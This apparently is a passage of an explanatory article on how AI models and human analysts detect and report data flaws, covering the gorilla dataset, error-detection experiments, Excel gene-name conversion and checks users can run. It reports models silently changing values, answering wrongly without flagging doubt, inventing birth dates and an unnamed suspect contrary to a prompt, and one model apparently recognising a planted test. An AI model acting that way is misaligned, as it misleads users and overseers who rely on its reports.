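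Gohel then asked both models to look at the plot again. GPT-4o, which now had the plot as an uploaded image, replied that the points had "unintentionally formed an artistic pattern" and offered to draw them differently. Claude noticed that both columns had suspiciously sharp limits, with every BMI between 15 and 32. After Gohel uploaded GPT-4o's plot, Claude concluded in its third reply that the data was artificial or heavily processed and advised caution about drawing conclusions from it. Claude never recognised the gorilla, but this was a good flag for a user who wants to know whether to trust the data.

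The students and the chatbots seem to have failed at different steps. Many of the students with hypotheses never drew the plot, whereas the chatbots drew it but didn't notice what it showed. Claude may not have received the plot as an image, because it wrote code for a dashboard that displayed the plot to the user.

*OpenAI vs the gorilla dataset*, an undated blog post, describes a similar result with OpenAI's data analysis tool. The tool plotted the gorilla without mentioning it and reported a highly significant difference in BMI between men and women. These are single conversations with old models. Posit's plot tests suggest that newer models would do better, but the gorilla is now well known, so a model that spotted it today might recognise it from its training data.

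Gohel's post also appears to contain a human error. According to the students' instructions, the file ending in "w" holds the women and the file ending in "m" holds the men. The code at the top of the post labels everyone in the "w" file male and everyone in the "m" file female. If Gohel uploaded the table that this code produces, every comparison of the sexes in the chatbots' replies is reversed. The chatbots could hardly have detected this, because the evidence was in the original file names and not in the table.

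### How working analysts find problems

Working analysts usually know more about their data than the students did. For *Enterprise Data Analysis and Visualization*, Kandel, Paepcke and colleagues (2012) interviewed 35 analysts from 25 organisations about their work, including how they discover problems in their data.

Much of this is profiling, or checking the contents of each column before using it. The analysts looked for extreme values, duplicates and gaps, and checked assumptions such as whether one column was always greater than another. They had much more trouble detecting missing rows than empty cells. Wongsuphasawat, Liu and Heer (2019) also found in *Goals, Process, and Challenges of Exploratory Data Analysis* that profiling was a common goal among the 18 analysts they interviewed. A model that can run code can do all of these checks from the file alone, although the agents that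 cleaned the hotel bookings rarely went beyond simple initial checks.

Profiling doesn't reveal what a column means. One analyst told Kandel and colleagues that many dates had no time zone, so the analysts had to work it out from geographic information. Another company had four columns of job titles that often conflicted, and no record of which was current. At a third company, somebody had used a mostly empty longitude column to store unrelated data. A model could infer a time zone if the file included locations, and it could detect an impossible longitude such as 4,000. It couldn't determine which job title was current unless the data or supplied documentation included that information.

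The analysts often settled such questions by asking a colleague. One of them, who worked in online advertising, had assumed that nobody would see a campaign's advert more than 15 times, but some users had seen it up to 300 times. The analysts checked the campaign's settings, talked to other people about its logic, and then looked closely at those users. They learned that users who "change states" became eligible for another 15 views. The numbers were correct, so a model that removed everyone above 15 as an outlier would have deleted real data.

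A hospital dataset contained records of four pregnant males under the age of ten. The analyst who described it was reluctant to filter them out, because that would destroy data based on an assumption about what the records meant. An analyst can call the hospital to check. A model that has only the file can ask the user, who may not know, or report the four records and explain how it handled them. Flagging the problem therefore matters more for a model than for an analyst who can resolve it before writing the report.

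These interviews can't show how often analysts catch problems. Kandel and colleagues recruited through their own contacts, mostly in Northern California, and aimed to describe analysts' work rather than measure how common each practice was. The analysts also couldn't describe problems they never found.

### Paying people to find errors

To measure what people miss, researchers need to plant errors in the data. Klein, Goodhue and Davis (1997) did this in *Can humans detect errors in data?*, challenging earlier research suggesting that people are poor at finding such errors. They found that clear goals and incentives can change how well people detect errors.

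*User Detection of Errors in Data* (Klein, 1998) describes the task used in this line of research, in which participants have 90 minutes to calculate employees' pensions from personnel records that contain planted errors. This resembles an ordinary request to a chatbot, because the person has a calculation to do and the data for it contain errors. Researchers measure the hit rate (equivalent to recall in the tests of models) and the false alarm rate, which is the share of correct values that the person flagged.

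*Incentives, Base Rate Expectations, and False Alarms* (Klein, 2001) summarises two of the experiments. In the first, some participants could win $100 in a contest where finding errors counted three times as much as calculating pensions. For others, the calculations counted three times as much. The incentives affected the share of errors people found but not the share of correct values they flagged. When the contest also penalised false alarms, people flagged 3% of the correct values instead of 5%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

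In the second experiment, some participants first worked through records with an error rate of 30%, and others through records with an error rate of 4%. Both this experience and the incentives affected hits and false alarms. Members of one of the nine groups, who were used to few errors and were then offered the prize for finding them, raised more than seven false alarms each on average. Every other group averaged fewer than one per person.

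Perhaps people who want a prize and find little to report start flagging values that are merely odd. Similarly, GPT-6 Astra stopped more of the sound analyses in *DMAIC-Bench* once it had permission to stop. An employer who tells staff to be more vigilant about clean data may therefore face the same trade-off as a user who adds a warning to a prompt.

Klein recognised that students might not find many errors. In a later experiment, she planned to give some participants a practice dataset with 20 errors and exclude anyone who found fewer than five. She recruited enough people to allow for up to 40 exclusions.

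Professionals may do better. Klein (2007), in *Detection and correction of data errors*, concluded that actuaries who advise on pensions are effective at detecting errors, and that incentives and the importance of an error affect how they detect them. Klein and colleagues had earlier interviewed 25 professionals, including actuaries and bond analysts, and found that how many errors people expected was linked to what they reported about detecting them. Expecting errors may make people look harder, but people who find many errors would also come to expect more.

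### A score of 99

Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases*, ran a larger experiment with a placeholder much like the clinic's 9999. They put it in a coding test for people applying for research positions at the World Bank. The 1,036 applicants in the study had to estimate how much a teaching programme had improved pupils' test scores in two states. The accompanying data dictionary listed 99 as the code for a missing score.

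The applicants first read about six real trials of similar programmes, all with positive results, and most predicted a similar effect. The programme in the test data had almost no effect, but leaving the 99s in made it appear to raise scores by about 0.15 standard deviations in one state and lower them by 0.16 in the other. Ferman and Finamor randomly chose which state each applicant analysed first.

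People were almost 20% more likely to detect the error when it produced the unexpected, negative result. For example, if half of them would have detected it when it produced a positive result, just under 60% would have detected it when it produced a negative one.

The models in Posit's tests often described the trend they expected instead of the one in the plot. Similarly, Ferman and Finamor's applicants were less likely to look for an error when the result was what they expected. This is a problem for anyone who relies on a person to check a model's work. If a model includes a placeholder value in an average and gets a plausible figure, the reviewer has less reason to open the file.

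Errors also remain after much more careful checking than a job applicant can do in a test. Ferman and Finamor cite a mass replication that found coding errors in a quarter of the studies it covered, which were published after 2022 in 12 leading economics and political science journals.

### People and models on the same hospital records

Matheson, Castillo and colleagues (2026) compared people and models directly in *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance*. American hospitals send data to national registries, and trained staff called abstractors collect it from patients' medical records. In the main part of the study, two certified abstractors independently answered questions about 25 heart patients, then discussed their disagreements and agreed on one answer to each question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the more complex questions and Claude Haiku 3.5 the simpler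 ones.

The abstractors agreed on about 98% of the answers before any discussion. Of the models' 4,214 responses, 87% matched the abstractors' final answer exactly, 2% matched partly and 9% were wrong. The models declined to answer in 1% of cases.

The final answers came from the same two people, so the study can't measure how often both were wrong. If one of them was right each time they disagreed, each would have matched the final answer about 99% of the time on average, well above the models' rates.

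The models averaged 96% accuracy on whether a patient had received a drug or had a particular complication, 77% on questions that needed clinical interpretation, and 62% on the timing of events. The timing average comes from only four questions, which asked when the procedure started (88%), when it ended (80%), when the patient left hospital (60%) and when the patient arrived (20%). Without the arrival question, it would be 76%, about the same as for clinical interpretation.

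Arrival is difficult because a triage note, an ambulance handoff and a nurse's intake form may each give a different time. The models' instructions were to answer when confident and otherwise decline. The paper's percentages for individual questions show how often they did so:

| Question | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the visit to the catheter lab | 3 | 22 | 0 |
| Arrival date and time | 5 | 20 | 0 |
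| Discharge date and time | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| Patient's weight | 18 | 5 | 2 |
| Planned bypass surgery | 17 | 1 | 6 |

The model probably avoided several errors on planned bypass surgery by declining to answer. It never declined on arrival times and gave 20 wrong answers, so the hospital would have had no sign that these dates needed checking.

Even a refusal would have been only a weak flag, because it doesn't explain what is wrong. A better response would have been "The triage note has 14:02, but the ambulance record has 13:51." Many of the questions didn't allow such an answer, because the model had to choose from a fixed list or decline.

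The abstractors' 98% is a measure of agreement, not of flagging. They resolved conflicts by reading further and talking, and the final answer contains only one arrival time, with no mention of the others. The 98% is also an average over many easy questions. Matheson and colleagues didn't record agreement for each type, so the two people may have disagreed much more often about arrival times. (All four authors work for or advise Carta Healthcare, the company that ran the study and whose abstractors produced the reference answers.)

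### Would an analyst have raised it?

What human analysts notice depends on who they are and what they have been asked to do. A pension actuary or registry abstractor who knows the records well and expects to find mistakes in them would probably notice many of the problems that models miss. At the clinic, a physiotherapist who uses the scale every day would know that it shows pounds.

We have much less reason to trust an analyst who has just received an unfamiliar file and a question to answer. Many students missed the gorilla under those conditions, and the job applicants' attention to the 99s depended partly on whether they liked the result. Specialists also miss some flaws, such as the shifted lead times in the hotel bookings.

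Raising a problem takes both noticing it and telling someone. Klein's participants flagged errors, but they were in studies of error detection, some of them for a prize. Ferman and Finamor used the estimates applicants submitted to judge whether the applicants had found the 99s, which is closer to how RADAR scores a model. None of these studies measured how often analysts tell the client about bad values they find during ordinary work. An analyst might well drop the £9,999 fee and report the correct average without thinking to mention it.

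The evidence therefore supports "a human analyst would have raised it" more as a description of good practice than as a prediction of what people do. The clinic can still fairly hold a chatbot to that standard, as it would a paid analyst, but a person given the same file might not have raised the problem.

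## What a missing flag tells the reader, and what to check

Software was changing people's data without warning long before language models could analyse a spreadsheet. The best-documented case comes from genetics. Many genes have short names that look like dates. When a researcher opens a list of them in Excel, the program by default changes SEPT2 to 2-Sep and MARCH1 to 1-Mar without showing a message.

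### Genes that became dates

Zeeberg, Riss and colleagues described the problem in *Mistaken Identifiers* in 2004. While they were testing their own software, it kept rejecting some gene names as unknown, and they traced the fault to Excel. Excel converted at least 30 gene names to dates and read more than 2,000 laboratory identifiers as numbers in scientific notation, so that 2310009E13 became 2.31E+13.

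Nobody can reverse these changes from the converted value alone. For example, Excel converted the names of two different genes, MARC1 and MARCH1, to 1 March.

Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta (2016), in *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*, searched the data files that accompany papers published in 18 journals from 2005 to 2015. Of the 3,597 papers with gene lists in Excel, 704 (19.6%) contained converted gene names.

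Five years later, Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021), in *Gene name errors*, repeated the search on papers from 2014 to 2020 and found converted names in 3,436 of 11,117, or 30.9%. This share is about half higher than in the first survey, but the two aren't directly comparable, because the new search covered many more journals and also recognised dates that had turned into five-digit numbers. (Excel stores 2 September 2006 as 38962 and shows that number if the cell's format is changed.) About 16% of the affected files they classified had such errors. Without them the share would be roughly 26%, so the wider choice of journals probably explains much of the remaining difference. The yearly figure in the second survey stayed between 28% and 33%, which suggests that the publicity in 2016 had little effect.

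### Through review and into reuse

The authors missed the errors in every one of these files, and reviewers and editors presumably missed them in most. Affected files in the 2016 survey contained an average of 24 converted names. If 24 of the 20,000 names in a list have become dates, a reviewer who looks at 50 random rows has only a 6% chance of seeing one. Both surveys recommend sorting the column instead, which moves all 24 to the top.

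Some errors were much easier to find than that. Ziemann and colleagues recorded several in the first few lines of a file, which they took as a sign that nobody had reviewed it properly. Papers in prestigious journals had errors too. In the later survey, 39 of the 74 *Cell* papers with Excel gene lists had errors, perhaps because papers in such journals come with more and longer lists.

The errors then spread as other people reused the data. Zeeberg and colleagues found a date in place of a gene name in LocusLink, a carefully curated public database, and traced it to a map of matching human and mouse genes. A user of LocusLink would have had no reason to suspect Excel. In the 2016 survey, 166 of the 987 affected files had no other column that a reader could use to recover the original names.

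It is unclear how much harm these errors did. Abeysooriya and colleagues acknowledge the argument that they rarely affect a paper's conclusions, but see them as a symptom of a larger problem with silent errors in large files. The harm depends on the research question. A missing SEPT2 hardly changes an average over 20,000 genes, but it matters a lot to somebody who studies SEPT2.

According to its *Summer newsletter 2020* (2020), the HUGO Gene Nomenclature Committee (HGNC), which approves the names of human genes, first tried to tell researchers how to change their Excel settings, but it could not reach everyone who used Excel for gene lists. So during 2019 it renamed MARCH1 to MARCHF1, SEPT1 to SEPTIN1 and DEC1 to DELEC1, along with others like them. *The importance of being the HGNC* (Bruford, Braschi and colleagues, 2022) gives the total as 27 genes and reports that users with tens of thousands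 of genes often "had no idea the auto-correction was occurring".

This did not end the problem. *Gene Updater*, which presents a tool for repairing the names, reports date errors in 28 of 81 journal files from June 2022 that contained gene names. The sample is small and was found through a website that tracks these errors, so the share may be too high. The tool repaired 22 of the 28 files. It failed on files that contained the dates 1 or 2 March and had no other column to identify the gene.

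Microsoft has since announced a setting that turns the conversion off, and an optional warning that appears when Excel is about to convert data in a text file (Fifadra, 2023, *Control data conversions in Excel for Windows and Mac*). Several users replied that neither worked for them. Conversion is the default, according to Microsoft's *Set automatic data conversions*, and someone who has never heard of the problem is unlikely to look for the setting.

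Python does not turn gene names into dates, so a code agent won't create this error, but the data it reads may already contain it. If the agent matches two tables by gene name and one of them contains "2-Sep" instead of "SEPT2", the SEPT2 row in the other table has no match and drops out of the result.

### What silence is worth

Someone who receives an analysis with no flags is in much the same position as a reader of those gene lists. The data may be sound, or the model may have missed or left out a problem. How likely each explanation is depends on three numbers:

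- p, the share of files that have a serious problem
- f, the flag rate, here the share of faulty files for which the model reports the problem
- a, the false-alarm rate, here the share of sound files that it flags anyway

The chance that a file has a problem when the model hasn't flagged one is

p(1 − f) / [p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − a)]

Assume that 30% of files have a serious problem, that the model flags 57% of them, and that it raises a false alarm on 10% of sound files. Out of 1,000 files, 300 have a problem, and the model says nothing about 129 of these. It also says nothing about 630 of the 700 sound files. The chance of a problem after silence is therefore

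0.129 / (0.129 + 0.630) = 17%

A missing flag lowers the chance that a file has a serious problem from 30% to about one in six. With a flag rate of 90%, the chance falls to 0.030 / (0.030 + 0.630), or 4.5%.

The 30%, 10% and 90% figures are assumptions, while 57% is the share of unhinted hazards that Claude Haiku 4.5 reported in Chen and Arifuzzaman's benchmark. A user who works with clean exports from a single database might put the share of faulty files at 10%, and someone who combines old spreadsheets from several offices might put it at 60%. For these cases, the next table shows the chance that a file has a problem when the model flags nothing, still assuming a 10% false alarm rate. It includes a flag rate of 16%, the highest any model could have reached without a follow-up question in Posit's test of subtle flaws in plots.

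| Files with a serious problem | Flag rate 16% | Flag rate 57% | Flag rate 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.4% | 5.0% | 1.2% |
| 30% | 28.6% | 17.0% | 4.5% |
| 60% | 58.3% | 41.7% | 14.3% |

In the 16% column, the user learns almost nothing about subtle flaws from the model not mentioning one.

The 57% is hard to use at all because Chen and Arifuzzaman counted hazards, not files. Suppose a file has three problems and the model has a 57% chance of reporting each, independently of the others. It will miss all three only 8% of the time, so a report with no flags would be better evidence of a clean file than the calculation above suggests. But it will report all three only 19% of the time. In the remaining 74% of cases (figures are rounded), the user gets at least one warning but isn't told about every problem. A good flag about one column might even make the user less inclined to check the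 others.

The chances aren't really independent or equal, either. In the same benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always reported unit conversions but almost never reported a mismatch between the data and its documentation. If it mentioned neither problem on files like those, that would be strong evidence about the units but almost none about whether the data matched its documentation.

(The 17% is also the chance of a problem in the data, not of a wrong answer. It includes files that the model repaired correctly without saying so.)

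### What good writing adds

Most analyses come with a well-organised explanation, but that isn't evidence that the data is sound. An observation is evidence of sound data only if it is more likely when the data is sound than when it isn't, and a language model can write fluently in both cases. Copilot, for example, described the emotional styles of two countries in detail when the answers from both were identical. A reader who puts the chance of a problem at 17% should still put it at 17% after noticing the clear headings and confident tone.

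Specific statements are more useful because somebody can check them. If a model writes "I used all three orders and read the dates day first", the shop owner can compare both claims with what she knows.

*How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023) reports a user study in which analysts worked through realistic AI-written analyses. They often relied on quick sanity checks of the data, and they needed to understand operations such as sums and counts to verify how the AI had grouped it. A quick check would probably catch the clinic's mean fee of £2,036.80, but probably not the £48.74 that resulted from the same placeholder in a longer file. In Ferman and Finamor's experiment, people were also less likely to detect an error if it led to the result they expected. Polished writing may make errors even harder to detect by making a plausible figure look finished, but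 this is a guess, and the user study supports it only indirectly.

*The Code Says 999999*, a chapter of a guide to using language models for official statistics, gives an example of an error that can't be found by reading the output. A plumber has entered 999999 as his industry code, although he describes his work as fixing toilets and sinks. A model can replace this with the correct code, 238220. But if it chose another real code by mistake, the result would, in the chapter's words, look "like a valid code". The error would then be harder to notice than the original 999999, and it would pass into every table that sorts businesses by industry.

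### Six checks, in order

The checks below start before the analysis and end with a test of the model itself. Researchers don't appear to have tested them all together, and some are better supported than others.

| Check | What it catches | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ask for a data report before the analysis | Problems the model can detect but wouldn't otherwise report | Tests of similar requests |
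| 2. Count rows and usable values before and after each step | Lost or duplicated records | Reasoning from known failures |
| 3. Make date parsing fail on unexpected formats | Mixed date orders and silent fallbacks | Documented software behaviour |
| 4. Allow "unknown" in every field | Forced guesses and placeholders | Mixed results in related tests |
| 5. Rerun with the other date reading | Ambiguities that change the answer | Reasoning |
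| 6. Plant a known error | A model that doesn't report that kind of error | Widely used in research, untested as a routine for users |

For the data report, the user can ask the model to list each column's meaning, unit, lowest and highest values, number of blanks, and any ambiguous values before changing anything. Naming the kinds of problem to look for helps, since GPT-4o didn't look for outliers when Spreafico and colleagues asked it only to clean a table. The closest test of this check is Chen and Arifuzzaman's planning routine. With it, Haiku flagged 74% of problems without a hint, up from 57%, though part of that gain may have come from software that read the submissions more tolerantly. If the full gain carried over to whole files and the false alarm rate stayed at 10%, the chance that a file has a problem when the model flags nothing would fall from 17% to 11%.

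The report also gives the user something to correct. If it lists kilograms as the unit for the clinic's weights, a physiotherapist can reply that the scale shows pounds. Nigenda, Dotter and Burns (2026), in *Trusting your LLM*, tested models on 35 tasks with American census survey data and found that poorly labelled variables and weak documentation made results worse across models, though they don't say by how much. The finding is still a good reason to settle what the columns mean before calculating an average.

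Counting rows is quick, and it would have exposed the join that made a table 260 times too large. But a row count can miss lost values. The shop's table still had all three rows after pandas lost two of its dates, so the user should also ask how many values went into each figure. A number from outside the file, such as the clinic's own count of appointments, also helps, because a count taken from an incomplete file will look consistent.

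A row count will not detect values that were changed in place. *The Code Says 999999* describes a hypothetical model that has to combine three surveys of household income, one of which records only bands such as $25,000–$49,999. The model might replace each band with its midpoint without mentioning it. Households on $26,000 and $49,000 would then both have a recorded income of about $37,500, and the number of rows would be unchanged.

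For dates, the user can tell the model to specify the format and to stop if any cell doesn't fit it. In pandas, this means using `format='%d/%m/%Y'` for day-first dates and leaving `errors` at its default. The software's behaviour is documented, so this check hardly needs an experiment. However, it can't catch a wrong format that every date happens to fit, as with the shop's delivery dates. To protect gene names, the user can import the column into Excel as text.

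Letting a model answer "unknown" removes one reason for it to make something up. A model that has to fill every field is in the same position as whoever typed the clinic's £9,999. Ideally, a separate note should give the reason, since "not recorded" and "two records disagree" call for different action. But a model may not use this option. In the study of hospital records, the models could decline to answer but never did so on arrival times, most of which they got wrong.

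Rerunning the analysis with the other reading of the dates shows whether the ambiguity matters. If the two answers differ, as they do for the shop's order A, the user needs to ask the clerk; otherwise the question can wait. This check covers only the figure the user compares. The mean for the shop's full year came out right despite the misread dates, so it is worth comparing the shortest and longest intervals too.

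The same approach works for units. The clinic's average weight is 139.6 kg if the header is right and about 63 kg if the scale shows pounds, and most people would know which to believe. (Zhang and colleagues' shuffled copies are also a kind of rerun, but they don't change how the model reads a date, so they wouldn't settle an ambiguous one.)

The last check is to plant an error in a copy of the file, ask the usual question, and see whether the model reports the error. One success is weak evidence, because even a model that flags only 57% of such errors would report a single planted error more often than not. A miss is more informative, because it is 4.3 times as likely from that model as from one that flags 90%. If the user plants one error in each of five copies, the stronger model will report all five 59% of the time and the weaker one only 6% of the time.

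The planted error should resemble the one the user is worried about. A model that reports a fee of 9999 may still overlook a wrong unit. The error should also be in the middle of the file, since a model may see the first few rows however it approaches the task. And it shouldn't be too strange, or the model may realise it is being tested, as Claude Opus 4.6 apparently did with Frailey's duplicated survey.

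### Birth dates that nobody wrote

OpenSanctions maintains a database of people and companies under sanctions or otherwise considered a risk. It uses language models to extract names, birth dates and other details from press releases and similar documents. According to its published account, *Here’s everything that goes wrong when AI does text extraction*, the results are mostly right, but a model sometimes drops "jr" from a name, which could confuse a father with his son.

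In one example, the model supplied a birth date, a birthplace and a family relationship, none of which had any basis in the text. In another, the prompt told the model to leave out unnamed people, but it created an entry for a suspect the article didn't name, using a placeholder for the name.

Most of the six checks would miss the invented birth date. It is a valid date in the expected format, no row has disappeared, and there is only one way to read it. A planted test, in which someone gives the model a press release with no birth date, might show that it tends to invent one. But to find the error in a particular record, a person has to look at the source.

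At OpenSanctions, analysts see the source and the extracted data side by side and correct any mistakes before accepting the record. This leads them to check whether the text supports the date, which is a better test than whether the date looks plausible. The number of corrections ranges from a handful to hundreds per dataset, and OpenSanctions plans to use them to test and improve the extraction. It doesn't give an error rate or say how many mistakes its reviewers miss, so its account shows why the review is necessary but not how well it works.

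OpenSanctions reviews everything because a mistake could label an innocent person as a risk, or let a sanctioned one through. The clinic couldn't reasonably compare 4,000 sessions with its appointment book, but it could check a random sample. If 60 rows all match, the share of wrong rows is probably below 5%, because a file with that many errors would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. A sample of that size would include the single 9999 in row 3,112 only 1.5% of the time, so the receptionist would do better to sort the fees to find it.
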